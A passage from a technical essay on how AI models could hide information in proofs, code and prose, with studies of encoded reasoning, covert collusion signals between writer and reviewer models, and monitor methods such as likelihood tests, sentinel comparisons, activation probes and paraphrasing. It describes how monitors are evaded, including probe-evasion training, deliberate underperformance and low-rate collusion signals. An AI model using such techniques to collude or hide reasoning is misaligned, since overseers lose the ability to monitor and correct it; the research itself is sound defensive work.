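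| Free choice | Options | Bits by counting | Favourite chosen | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemma for the conclusion | 4 | 2.0 | 80% | 1.04 |
| Order of the five steps | 120 | 6.9 | 90% | 1.16 |
| Tactic for each step | 3 each | 7.9 | 80% each | 4.61 |
| Name of each step | 8 each | 15.0 | 90% each | 3.75 |
| A redundant step | none, or one in any of 5 places | 2.6 | none, 95% | 0.40 |
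| Whole proof | | 34.4 | | 10.96 |

On these assumptions, a short proof can hide about as much information as a short script. Redundant steps could add far more, since a proof can contain any number of them and still be valid. A simplifier can remove some of these steps, and *ProofOptimizer* (2025) trains language models to do this. But if several good proofs are still possible after simplification, the choice among them can hide some information.

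### A certificate from an untrusted solver

Machine-written proofs can be vastly longer, and no person needs to read them. *A Lean-Certified Proof of K₈(4,2) = 23* (Florath, 2026) gives an example. There are 4,096 four-digit words that use only the digits 0 to 7, and the task is to choose as few of them as possible so that every word differs from some chosen word in at most two positions. Earlier work had shown that the minimum was 22 or 23, and Florath proved that it is 23.

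The proof has two parts. A computer search found a list of 23 words that works, and Lean checks the list against all 4,096 words. To rule out 22 words, Florath reduced the problem to two lists of 10,880 and 10,944 logical conditions. A SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that meet such conditions, then produced a step-by-step proof that neither list can be satisfied.

In *Formal Foundations and Proof-Carrying Certificates for q-ary Covering Codes in Lean 4* (Florath, 2026), a certificate is an object that Lean can check independently of whatever program suggested it. Florath calls the solver "only an untrusted producer". Lean replays every step of the refutations and proves that the stored conditions are the right ones for the problem, so a bug in the solver could produce a useless file but not a false theorem. The same holds for the AI assistants Codex and Claude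 Code, which helped to work out lemmas and draft the Lean code.

That independence protects the theorem but doesn't limit how much information the list can hide. Lean would accept the 23 words in any of 23! orders, so their order could encode about 74 bits. Renaming the digits separately in each position, or rearranging the four positions, also turns one valid list into another. This allows up to (8!)⁴ × 4! versions, or another 66 bits. The list could therefore hold a 128-bit key, and Lean would still accept it.

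The refutations offer far more space. The stored files, including two extra versions for auditing, take up about 11 megabytes, or 88 million bits. Most of those bits are probably forced, but if one in a thousand were free, the files could hold 88,000 hidden bits. That is more than four times the estimate for the large code change at the leaderboard's rates.

### Discarding the proof

People need the code to run a program and the words to follow an explanation, but they don't need to see a proof to learn whether a theorem is true. A trusted computer can check the proof and pass on only the theorem and the verdict, so any information hidden in the proof's words, names or refutation steps doesn't reach the reader. In Florath's case, the reader would receive the statement K₈(4,2) = 23 and the verdict instead of 11 megabytes of certificate data.

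The advantage disappears if anyone keeps the proof for other uses. Mathematicians often want to know why a theorem is true, which the verdict doesn't explain. Others may want to repeat the check, which is why Florath published his files. A model that later reads or trains on an archived proof could receive anything hidden in it. An archive that only proof checkers can open would allow repeat checks without that risk, but it would be of little use to mathematicians.

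The checker also has to be trustworthy. Lean's kernel took about 14 minutes and 143 gigabytes of memory to check the main file of Florath's proof. A faster mode took three minutes and under six gigabytes, but it requires the user to trust Lean's compiler as well as the kernel.

Even a perfect checker passes on some information besides the truth of the theorem. Timing is the easiest source of this information to control. If proofs have a one-hour limit and the reader learns to the nearest minute when one arrived, the delay can carry up to 5.9 bits. Holding every result until the end of the hour removes those bits.

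A model can also convey information through its choice of theorem, up to ten bits if it picks one problem from a list of 1,000. If it also writes the formal statement, it can choose the variable names, the order of the assumptions and the strength of the result. For example, a model that could prove K₈(4,2) ≤ 23 might report only that K₈(4,2) ≤ 24, which is also true. The reader can remove these choices by fixing the exact statement in advance.

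The model can still hide information in its choice of which theorems to report as proved. A checker can reject a false proof, but it can't tell whether a model that reports failure has found a valid proof and withheld it. If a model normally proves nine in ten of the theorems it receives, its pattern of successes and failures over 100 theorems can carry up to 47 bits without changing the success rate. The limit is lower if the monitor can tell which theorems are hard.

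## What models can hide without outside help

A 200-token answer from Mistral can hold about 280 hidden bits, but in the tests behind that figure, a separate program did the calculations and picked each token. Outside programs also placed the watermarks in code. A model working alone has to do all this within the calculation that produces its answer, so it may be unable to use much of that capacity.

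The model and its reader also need a shared rule for encoding the message. The model needs enough computation to find wordings that fit the rule, and the reader needs enough to recover the message from them. If hiding information makes answers worse, training will tend to remove the behavior, and people may wonder about the odd phrasing.

### A rule taught by fine-tuning

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning*, showed that GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model now long out of date, could use such a rule to reason. The model answered political questions from a user whose short biography gave their birth year and whether they had liked the president elected when they were a certain age. To match the user's views, the model had to add the age to the birth year, recall who won that election and combine the winner's politics with the like or dislike.

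When trained to answer immediately, GPT-3.5 matched the user's views only 54 per cent of the time. A language model passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and it can feed a result from the last layer back into the first only by writing it down. GPT-3.5 couldn't complete all the steps in one pass through those layers.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 2,000 examples in which the first sentence of the answer depended on the election year, with a different sentence for each of the 18 elections from 1952 to 2020. For 1972, it was "To finalize my beliefs, I will deliberate over the matter at hand." The rest of the reasoning remained hidden, and agreement with the user rose to 80 per cent.

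A choice among 18 openings carries at most log₂ 18 ≈ 4.2 bits. The final answer depended on only about one of those bits, whether the winner was liberal or conservative.

As a control, the researchers trained another model to begin with one of the same 18 sentences, chosen at random. It did no better than the model that answered directly, so the gain came from the information in the opening, not the extra words. In two of the six training runs, the model did not learn to use the code accurately. The 80 per cent average includes those two runs. If they did no better than the model that answered directly, the other four averaged about 93 per cent.

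The model didn't invent this code. Roger and Greenblatt thought that later models might, because training can reward right answers while penalising reasoning that is too long or unwelcome, and because reinforcement learning can find behaviour that is rare in human writing. They cite CycleGAN, a network that converts one kind of image into another and learned on its own to hide details in its pictures so that it could reconstruct the originals. This example is weaker evidence than it looks, because an image network can change pixels by tiny amounts and improve gradually, while a language model has to find a usable code by trying out words.

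There was also evidence that models of the time were not storing results in the exact wording of their reasoning. Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that rewording a model's written reasoning did not hurt its answers to maths and logic problems. The rewording should have lost any results stored that way.

### Passing a phrase under a supplied rule

Later evaluations mostly give the model a rule and test whether a message gets through. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes two from 2025. Zolkowski and colleagues tested message passing and encoded reasoning with different kinds of help. Karpov and colleagues tested prompted and trained models, including how explicit guidance about the method affected results. Such studies usually count a trial as successful if the reader returns the original message. If the reader doesn't, the score can't show whether the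 writer failed to hide the message or the reader failed to find it.

In October 2026, Tailor and colleagues scored hiding a phrase and reading it separately. Three of the smaller commercial models each wrote 2,400 replies to everyday requests. Each reply had to hide a phrase of one to four words and at most 20 characters, using one of six supplied rules. Another copy of the same model, which knew the request and the rule, then tried to read the phrase. Both copies could reason privately first. A program that knew the phrase checked the reply for it without relying on the reader.

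| Model | Checking program found the phrase | Second copy recovered the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 71% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 50% | 53% |

The readers did better than the program because it recognises only certain patterns. It couldn't explain 946 of the 4,821 successful readings, so its figures are minimums.

Many of these phrases were encoded but easy to see. In 1,524 of the 7,200 replies, the program found the phrase as a literal string of Base64, hexadecimal or binary, three standard ways of writing text as symbols. A human reader would certainly notice such a string, but might not understand it. Subtler patterns often spoiled the prose. When a monitor model compared Gemini's replies containing these patterns with its ordinary replies, it rated the coded reply more suspicious in 72 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the pattern.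 The success rates therefore overstate what these models could hide in an acceptable answer.

The payload is also smaller than it seems. Twenty freely chosen letters carry 94 bits, but the researchers drew their phrases from a list of 412, so each phrase carried at most 8.7 bits to someone with the list. The models didn't have the list, but they knew to expect a short phrase, which seems to have helped them guess. When the researchers changed one letter of the hidden phrase, Gemini returned the original phrase in 44 of 58 cases and the altered one in four. For example, it read "meeia molds us" as "media molds us". When they replaced the whole phrase, Gemini returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases. A model that corrects spelling can recover a phrase despite the writer's mistakes, but it can't reliably receive a random key.

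### Where the attempts fail

Some of the models' failures came from poor planning. One rule required them to spell out the phrase with the first letters of every other sentence, so a phrase of 20 letters needed 39 sentences. GPT-5.4 mini followed this rule completely in only 17 of 400 replies, and 337 of its replies were too short. When the rule used every sentence, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded in 210 replies and put 78 per cent of the letters in the right places. Claude followed the every-other-sentence rule completely in 262 replies, and Gemini did so in 338.

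Other failures came from the reader. In 168 replies, the checking program could rebuild the phrase but a copy of the model that wrote the reply missed it. Tailor and colleagues also gave all three models the same 158 replies, which carried the phrase in one of the subtler patterns. Gemini had written nearly all of these replies. It recovered 157 of the phrases, while GPT-5.4 mini recovered 19 and Claude recovered one.

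To find the cause, the researchers took 72 of Gemini's replies and gave the other two models increasing amounts of help.

| Help given to the reader | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The original rule only | 16 of 72 | 5 of 72 |
| Instructions for finding the symbols | 30 of 72 | 57 of 72 |
| The correct symbols | 72 of 72 | 56 of 72 |

The last row counts only exact answers, while the others ignore spacing and punctuation. Turning symbols into words was easy for GPT-5.4 mini and fairly easy for Claude. Both struggled to pull the right symbols out of ordinary text, an exact, tedious task that a short program does perfectly. Even when the researchers told them the method and marked the relevant passage, GPT-5.4 mini extracted all the symbols correctly from only 29 replies and Claude from only 31.

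Gemini may have succeeded partly because its copies share habits. In 675 of its replies, the phrase followed patterns that the supplied rule did not spell out, and the second copy recovered 636 of those phrases. Only 23 of Claude's replies and eight of GPT-5.4 mini's contained such patterns. The writer and the reader may have filled the gaps in the rule in the same way, although the experiment can't show which pattern, if any, the reader used. When the rule was explicit, different models could recover most of each other's phrases. GPT-5.4 mini recovered 43 of 45 phrases that Claude had encoded as instructed, and Claude recovered 26 of 27 from GPT-5.4 mini.

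Small open models did much worse. In a wider test with eight rules, Llama 3.1 8B recovered 9.3 per cent of its messages, and in nearly three-quarters of those cases the reply had stated the message in plain words. However, *Language Models can Learn High-Capacity Secure Steganography* (2026) shows that a model trained for the purpose can hide long random messages in its text at about 1.8 bits per token.

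### How many bits reasoning and collusion need

Encoded reasoning requires new bits at every step, because each intermediate result has to be in the text before the model can use it in the next step. If each result is one of 18 possibilities, as in Roger and Greenblatt's experiment, encoding it takes 4.2 bits.

At the rough rates for models' own output, 0.1 bits per token for routine code and 1.6 for prose, the model can hide a new result every 42 tokens in code and every three tokens in prose. A typical StarCoder solution to a HumanEval problem, at 59 tokens, has room for one result, while a 200-token prose answer has room for about 76. The large code change of 50,000 bytes can hold about 340, so a coding agent that writes at length has enough room in total, but its hidden reasoning would have to proceed slowly.

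These rates assume that the model uses all the entropy, but the one demonstration used far less. The opening for 1972 is about 14 tokens long and carries 4.2 bits, or 0.3 bits per token, about a fifth of the rate for prose. At the same efficiency, each result would take more than 200 tokens in routine code. Better encodings exist, but Roger and Greenblatt point out that they can need many sequential steps of calculation. A model that uses its layers for encoding and decoding has fewer left for the hidden reasoning.

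Collusion can require far less hidden information. Suppose one model writes code changes, another reviews them, and the writer wants the reviewer to approve one change in every thousand without scrutiny. They need only one agreed signal that rarely appears by accident. If a change contains four independent choices, and each has an acceptable form that programmers use one time in ten, all four unusual forms will appear together by accident about once in 10,000 changes. Over 10,000 changes, the reviewer then sees about ten real signals and one false one. With only three such choices, it would see about ten false signals, so about half the signals it acted on would be false.

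The table compares the two uses at the full entropy rates. The signal must have a probability of 1 in 10,000 in innocent text, so it takes log₂ 10,000, or 13.3, bits.

| What the model hides | Bits | Routine code | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| One intermediate result out of 18 | 4.2 | 42 tokens | 3 tokens |
| Fifty such results | 209 | about 2,100 tokens | about 130 tokens |
| One signal that rarely occurs by accident | 13.3 | 133 tokens | 8 tokens |

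A stretch of typical code needs 133 tokens to be that improbable, but four rare forms can fit in far fewer. The signal also uses very little of the available capacity over time, because a yes sent once in a thousand changes carries only 0.011 bits per change on average. The predictability of code therefore makes hidden reasoning harder but does little to prevent a prearranged signal.

A monitor who doesn't know the signal has to consider an enormous number of possible patterns. In collusion, arranging the signal is harder than hiding it from the monitor.

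### Studies of colluding agents

Researchers have usually helped the agents agree on a rule, either by giving them one or by rewarding them until they found one. Tailor and colleagues summarise several such studies. Motwani and colleagues (2024) tested agents on the skills that secret collusion requires, including ciphers and coordination, and on whether the group succeeded. Mathew and colleagues (2025) used rewards to produce hidden collusion and tested countermeasures. Their hidden message was a single bit, and the receiver was a small trained classifier rather than another chat model.

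Rippin and colleagues (2026) found that access to tools can help agents communicate covertly in more sophisticated ways, so monitoring a coding agent that can run programs is different from monitoring a model that can only write. They also studied agents that had made no explicit agreement. Skaf and colleagues (2025) found that models can learn encoded reasoning when training penalises what they write openly, which is close to what Roger and Greenblatt had predicted.

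None of this measures how often models collude in ordinary use. Tailor and colleagues told their models to hide the phrases, and they do not infer any intention to collude from the results.

### Code and comments

The evaluations above that measured payloads used prose. Roger and Greenblatt used general instructions and maths questions, and left code to future work. Tailor and colleagues used requests for everyday help. The tests of code watermarks relied on outside software, so they don't show how much a model can hide in code by itself either.

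Some of the failures in prose would probably be worse in code. A rule that needs 39 sentences can't work in a short function with two comments. The model writing the code also has to keep the program correct while hiding the message, and a model that can't reliably extract symbols from a paragraph would have similar trouble with a file.

Comments are the most likely exception. A model can phrase them much as it phrases an ordinary answer, so the 18-openings rule would work with 18 ways to begin a comment. If comments have the same 1.6 bits per token as other model-written prose, 30 tokens of comments hold as much as 480 tokens of routine code. A model that had learned to hide a result in prose might need to learn little more to hide one in comments. This is a guess based on the entropy figures. A fair test would have the same model hide the same payload in code with and without comments.

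### Reasoning without visible text

Meanwhile, models have come to need written reasoning less. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor these models are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

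According to AISI figures in 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The best earlier model AISI tested had managed problems that would take about six minutes.

A separate estimate is similar but less precise. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports how long a task, measured in human working time, Astra can complete with a 50% success rate without visible reasoning. The length is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but it could be anywhere from eight minutes to an hour. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly every task in the test set. Using data up to April 2026, the same group had predicted that models might pass seven minutes by 2028.

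The puzzle about presidents takes a person perhaps a minute, but GPT-3.5 couldn't solve it without a code. A model like Astra should be able to solve it without writing out its reasoning, so it wouldn't need to hide any in the opening sentence.

Better text prediction seems to be one cause. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study, found that models reason better without visible text when their base models have lower perplexity, which is 2 raised to the cross-entropy per token. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for this link. Some architectural changes also help. draganover notes reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which sends each token through the same layers more than once and so can take more steps before it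 has to write anything down.

If Bai and colleagues are right that entropy also falls as models improve, better models will have less room for a hidden channel and less use for one in their own reasoning. But the same ability to compute without writing out the steps could help a model do the exact encoding and decoding that Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini failed at.

Models are also gaining the control over their wording that a secret code would require. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that frontier models had little such control. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI had found by December that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning, although they still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI had told the models to leave the content out,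 and gave no figures for how often they do so in normal use. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase such control.

A monitor who reads only the text can't see a model's silent reasoning, and paraphrasing or reformatting the text won't reveal it. The monitor would need to probe the model's internal activity. But two separate models can't share their silent reasoning, so to collude they still have to pass at least one signal through something a monitor can read.

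## Detecting hidden information

A monitor who knows how often each wording normally appears can treat an unusual choice as evidence of a hidden message. This evidence is strongest in predictable text. Suppose a token in a program takes its usual form 99 times in 100, but a sender ignores those odds and uses the usual and rare forms equally often to carry one bit. The rare form is now 50 times as likely as in ordinary code, so each appearance adds log₂ 50, or 5.64, bits of evidence for a message. The usual form is about half as likely as before, so each appearance takes away 0.99 bits. The average is:

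D(P_S‖P_C) = 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) = 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits

This is the KL divergence with the two distributions in the opposite order from Cachin's, because it averages the evidence over texts that carry a message. Five such choices give 11.6 bits on average, which means the evidence favours a hidden message by about 3,000 to 1. If the token's two options are normally equally likely, the sender's choices match the usual probabilities, so both logarithms are zero and even a thousand such choices provide no evidence of a message.

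| Ordinary odds of the two forms | Average evidence per hidden bit | Hidden bits needed for average evidence of 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 0 bits | no number is enough |
| 70 to 30 | 0.13 bits | 80 |
| 90 to 10 | 0.74 bits | 14 |
| 99 to 1 | 2.33 bits | 5 |
| 99.9 to 0.1 | 3.98 bits | 3 |

Individual messages vary around these averages. With five choices at 99 to 1, one message in 32 uses only the usual forms, and the evidence then favours innocence by 30 to 1. A monitor who raises an alarm at two or more rare forms catches 81 per cent of the messages and accuses about one innocent writer in 1,000. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with that false-alarm rate catches more. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) uses the lemma as the starting point for its own detectors.

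The monitor also has to account for how rare hidden messages are. If one file in 10,000 contains one, evidence favoring a hidden message by 3,200 to 1 raises the probability that a particular file contains one to only about one in four.

If a monitor doesn't have enough evidence, it can keep reading, multiply the likelihood ratios together as new tokens arrive, and raise an alarm if the product ever reaches 1,000. Rose and colleagues explain that this limits false alarms because the expected value of the product stays at 1 for an innocent writer. An innocent writer therefore has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever setting off the alarm, however long the monitor watches.

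### When the monitor knows less

The 3,200 to 1 figure applies only if the monitor knows which five choices to check. Suppose the monitor doesn't know which five of 200 places in a code change the sender used. At each place, the common form is normally favored 99 to 1 over the rare one. Innocent changes of this kind contain two rare forms on average, and about one in 20 contains five or more. The sender's change contains between four and five on average, so a monitor who can only count rare forms across the whole change learns little.

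Rose and colleagues face a similar problem with groups of models. They know of no single test that is best in every case when the monitor doesn't know which models are colluding.

The monitor also needs the right odds. A programmer who innocently uses the rare form one time in five would add 0.34 bits of false evidence at each choice, so after 30 choices the calculation would wrongly favour a hidden message by 1,000 to 1. Sampling settings can cause the same kind of error. Raising a model's temperature from 1 to 1.5 changes odds of 99 to 1 into about 21 to 1. A different prompt or a newer version of the model can also shift the odds, and an outside monitor seldom knows all of these.

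Fine-tuning also makes hidden information harder to detect because it changes a model's probabilities even when nobody is hiding anything. In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) argue that a large KL divergence from the original model is therefore weak evidence of hidden messages. In their experiments, models fine-tuned to hide one bit per token mostly stayed within the range of perplexity and divergence that the researchers consider typical of heavy fine-tuning.

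One estimate is that a model could hide ten bits per token with a divergence of only about 0.04 bits. This understates the divergence because it assumes that the token the sender needs is always the second most likely, with a probability of 30 per cent against 50 for the first. Ten bits require a choice among 1,024 groups of tokens, and only one group can contain the second most likely token. The same formula gives a divergence of 2.33 bits for promoting the rare option at a token with odds of 99 to 1. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore provides much less cover in the predictable parts of a program than in open-ended prose.

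A sender who keeps every token at its ordinary probability, as in the range coding described earlier, leaves no statistical evidence. Predictable text then reduces how much the sender can hide, but it doesn't expose the hidden message. When one token is favored 99 to 1 at each step, each hidden bit needs at least 12 tokens.

Searching for known patterns doesn't solve the problem either. Tailor and colleagues first checked for messages written out in standard notations. Under one of their rules, this check found none in Gemini's 400 replies, yet a second copy of Gemini recovered the hidden phrase from 331 of them. The researchers then added six checks, which explained many of these replies and gave no false matches in 1,500 comparisons with unrelated phrases. But they had found the new patterns by studying the replies when they already knew the hidden phrases, which a real monitor wouldn't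 know.

### Comparing two readers

A monitor can also test what a message does for the model that receives it. In February 2026, Anwar and colleagues proposed giving the same message to two models. One is the suspected receiver. The other, which they call the sentinel, is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Both models answer a set of questions with and without the message, and the monitor measures how much the message improves each model's score. The steganographic gap is the receiver's improvement minus the sentinel's:

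Δ = I_rec − I_sen

Suppose a message raises the receiver's accuracy from 50 to 90 per cent and the sentinel's from 50 to 60. The gap is 40 − 10 = 30 percentage points. Dividing this by the receiver's 40-point improvement gives a normalised gap of 0.75, so the sentinel gained only a quarter as much as the receiver. The normalised gap is 0 if both models benefit equally and 1 if only the receiver benefits.

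This test doesn't require a sample of text without hidden messages. It could even detect a message with perfect statistical secrecy, because it measures the message's effect on the receiver.

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on encoded reasoning, where the sender and receiver are the same model. They first scrambled some of the words in a model's reasoning before showing it to the sentinel. As the share of scrambled words grew, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1. With a much smaller sentinel, the gap was negative when few words were scrambled, because good reasoning helped the weaker model more.

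They then trained models to use private code words while keeping track of coin flips. For the model with the largest code, the normalised gap was 0.92 with a sentinel that knew none of the code words, 0.29 with one that knew half of them, and about zero with an identical copy of the model. Letting the sentinel think for longer also reduced the gap for a model with a smaller code, because the sentinel worked out the code words more often.

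In the most realistic experiment, Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 2,000 to 6,000 examples of encoded reasoning, then asked it to solve programming problems while adding a backdoor that a secret input would trigger. They tested whether another model could recover the secret input from the reasoning. The gap grew with the amount of fine-tuning for every sentinel they tried. Oddly, sentinels based on GPT-4.1 had smaller gaps than those based on the newer GPT-5. They suggest that models from the same family may share patterns that help them decode each other's text, or that GPT-5's stricter safeguards may have limited its performance.

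The result depends on the question the monitor asks. In one set of scrambled maths solutions, the numbers remained readable, so the sentinel could use the reasoning to answer the maths problem, and the gap was near zero. But when the question was whether the reasoning mentioned being tested, the gap was large, because the scrambling had hidden the relevant words. A monitor who asked only about the maths would have missed this hidden information.

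The measure also excludes information that any capable reader can use. When a model conveyed loan decisions through the tone of its summaries, the receiver and the sentinel both predicted the decisions with 88 per cent accuracy. There was no positive gap, so the summaries contained no hidden information by this definition.

To use the test, the monitor must be able to intercept the message, replay it to both models, and score their answers without letting them act in the real world. The message must also take effect during the test, because a receiver that stores an instruction and acts on it a month later would pass. The monitor needs questions with known answers and must get both models to perform as well as they can, since an underperforming sentinel can make an innocent text look suspicious. A receiver can hide the gap between their scores by deliberately doing badly, although Anwar and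 colleagues argue that it would have to guess the sentinel's ability to do this convincingly.

These requirements suit encoded reasoning better than rare signals between colluding models. Suppose one in every thousand code changes carries a signal from the model that wrote it for a reviewing model to approve it. A sentinel that always predicts no signal is right 99.9 per cent of the time, so the average gap over all changes can't exceed 0.1 percentage points. Testing only dangerous changes would make the gap easier to see, but the monitor would first have to find them.

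### Evidence inside the model

A monitor who has the model itself can examine its activations, the numbers its layers compute while it writes. A probe is a small program trained to predict something from these numbers.

In January 2026, Westphal and colleagues tested probes on versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B that they had fine-tuned to take a 32-bit secret from the prompt and hide it in the answer. They put 1,000 known secrets into prompts unlike those used in training and tried to recover each secret from the models' activations. In the final layer, the probes got 95 to 100 per cent of the bits right for most of the fine-tuned models, compared with about 60 per cent for the original models. Using these probes required knowing how the output represented each bit. Another type, which predicted a numerical representation of the secret, did not require this and also distinguished the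 fine-tuned models from the originals.

The January tests compared each model with its clean original but didn't fix a false-alarm rate. Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) fixed one in June, in *Now You (Still) See Me*. They tested five open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, again with 32-bit secrets. They set the alarm threshold so that the original model would exceed it 5 per cent of the time, and flagged a fine-tuned model only if it exceeded the threshold in every layer they checked. They used two probes, a linear one, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, and a small neural network.

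| Models and prompts | Flagged by linear probe | Flagged by neural-network probe |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to hide secrets, varied prompts | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Also trained to evade probes, varied prompts | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Also trained to evade probes, fixed-template prompts | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Before the evasion training, the two probes missed different models, so together they flagged all five. After the training, neither probe worked, even though the researchers had used only linear probes in it. The models still delivered the complete secret in 58 to 79 per cent of answers.

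Both probes could detect the secrets again after Westphal and colleagues changed the test prompts. They prove, under simplified assumptions, that an evasive model has to mix the secret with incidental variation in the wording of its prompts. They therefore used 2,000 prompts built from one sentence template, changing only the topic, which left the models less variation to mix the secrets with. Reducing the free choices helps the monitor here too, although these choices are in the prompt rather than the answer.

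All these tests need a clean original model for comparison. The 5 per cent false-alarm rate applies to that original, so a model fine-tuned for an innocent purpose could set off the alarm more often. A developer who suspects that a model learned to hide information during its main training may have no clean version. The monitor also has to plant secrets of the kind the model would leak.

A model's hidden reasoning can sometimes be decoded without a clean original for comparison. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning in a simple cipher. They used the logit lens, which converts the activations of a middle layer into words as if that layer were the last. Many of the words came out in plain English, and the researchers could reconstruct whole passages of reasoning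 without examples of the correct decoding. Reasoning written in a more complex code might be much harder to read.

To detect collusion, a monitor can combine probe scores from several models. Rose and colleagues trained probes on committee discussions in which some members had secret instructions to collude, then tested them on blackjack games in which colluding players passed hidden signals. On each of four open models, the best method reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Language models that read the transcripts without examples of the signals couldn't tell the colluding games from the honest ones. The probes were only partly successful when collusion emerged without instructions.

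Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, give a reason to doubt such high scores. In earlier tests, only the colluders had received secret instructions, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instructions. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instructions and refused. The published probe didn't distinguish these refusers from the colluders (AUROC 0.46). A probe trained with refusers as honest examples scored 1.00, but only 0.61 after the researchers removed the instructions from the text given to the model.

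Some evidence of the decision to collude remained. When all the agents received the same prompt and chose for themselves, a probe trained on their choices scored 0.73 with the instructions removed. A version of this probe caught 45 per cent of collusion attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Probes also detected agents whose collusive goal came from training instead of a prompt, with an AUROC of 0.995.

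### Hidden bits in code

Very little of this evidence comes from tests on code. Anwar and colleagues' programming experiment examined the model's reasoning, not the programs it wrote. Mohsin and Rahman simulated 1,476 code reviews, but their monitors examined the reviewers' messages and activations. In 504 of those reviews, colluding agents tried to approve changes with flaws such as a missing access check. The closest test of a detector on code is Yang and colleagues', but it shows little about well-hidden messages because the watermark broke the syntax of nearly all the programs.

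Programmers already test code for other purposes, by running it and comparing the results with the expected ones. These tests miss information hidden in variable names or in the order of terms in a sum, because changing these doesn't change the results. Tests can reveal clumsy hiding that breaks the program, as the low pass rates of some watermarked code suggest. But programs fail for many innocent reasons, so a monitor would need to know the model's normal failure rate to notice a change.

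A compiler translates a program into instructions that a computer can run. It rejects invalid syntax, and many compilers warn about unused variables or code that can never run, which removes some of the easiest places to hide information. However, a compiler ignores comments and most spacing, and in a language such as C the names of local variables usually don't affect the instructions it produces. If two versions of a file compile to identical instructions, a monitor can tell that the differences between them don't affect behaviour, but not whether they carry a message.

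A human reviewer can see the names and comments that a compiler ignores, and can ask why a programmer wrote `0 == NumVal % i` instead of the usual form. But people can judge only roughly what is usual. In Casalnuovo and colleagues' experiment, participants preferred the line that a language model considered more probable only 62 per cent of the time. Reviewers also tend to look at one change at a time, so five rare forms in five separate changes might each look like a harmless quirk. But if each form normally appears one time in 100, a program that checked the right places and kept count would find that together they favour a hidden message by about 300 million to 1.

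A detector could use a language model to score each coding choice against the project's earlier code. A large project might supply thousands of examples written under the same style rules, a better guide to normal writing than a monitor of general prose usually has. The comparison would still produce false alarms if a new model had different habits from the programmers before it. Researchers would need to measure these false alarms by running the detector on innocent changes by the same model, and also test it on working programs with known hidden payloads.

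Hidden information would be harder to detect in semantic choices. If a program could meet its requirements by storing recent results either in memory or in a file, the choice could encode one bit. The program would compile and pass its tests either way, and a reviewer might have no reason to object. Even a large project may contain too few similar decisions to establish which option is normal.

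## What paraphrasing removes and what it leaves

By passing every output through a paraphraser, a monitor can damage hidden messages it hasn't detected. A message hidden in the wording then gets through only if the paraphraser happens to keep the words that carry it. In information theory, the paraphraser is noise between the sender and the receiver, and the remaining capacity is the amount of information the receiver can still get from the rewritten text.

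Call the hidden message M and the receiver's guess after the rewriting M̂. The mutual information between them is:

I(M; M̂) = H(M) − H(M | M̂)

The first term is the uncertainty about the message before the text arrives, and the second is the uncertainty left after the receiver guesses. If M is 30 random bits, all 30 get through when the guess is always right, and none do when the guess is independent of M.

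Suppose an answer illustrates a point with one of four equally good examples, and each example has eight equally good wordings. The choice of example can carry two bits, and the choice of wording can carry three. A paraphraser that keeps the example but picks a new wording at random removes the three bits in the wording and leaves the two in the example. In practice, paraphrasers keep some of the original wording and sometimes change the meaning by mistake.

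### Roger and Greenblatt's experiment

Roger and Greenblatt (2023) measured how much hidden information survives paraphrasing. A model wrote an answer containing a random message, GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the message. GPT-4 compared the answers with reference answers before the rewriting and again afterwards, since a paraphraser that spoiled the answers would be of little use.

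The researchers used 256 requests from AlpacaEval, a varied set of instructions with many open-ended questions, and 254 maths problems from AQUA-RAT. For the maths problems, they judged only the explanation, because the final answer is too easy to paraphrase.

Roger and Greenblatt tested six hiding schemes. Two were watermarks, adapted to carry several bits, that changed the token probabilities of Llama 2 7B. For the other four, they prompted GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to encode a message of 4 to 30 bits in its answer, for example through its choice of opening sentence. They expected the schemes to do better than a model of that time could alone, because the schemes could use ordinary programs and any number of calls to a model.

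To estimate the remaining capacity, they counted how often the decoder recovered the whole message. If the message has n bits and the decoder recovers it a fraction f of the time, their formula is:

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

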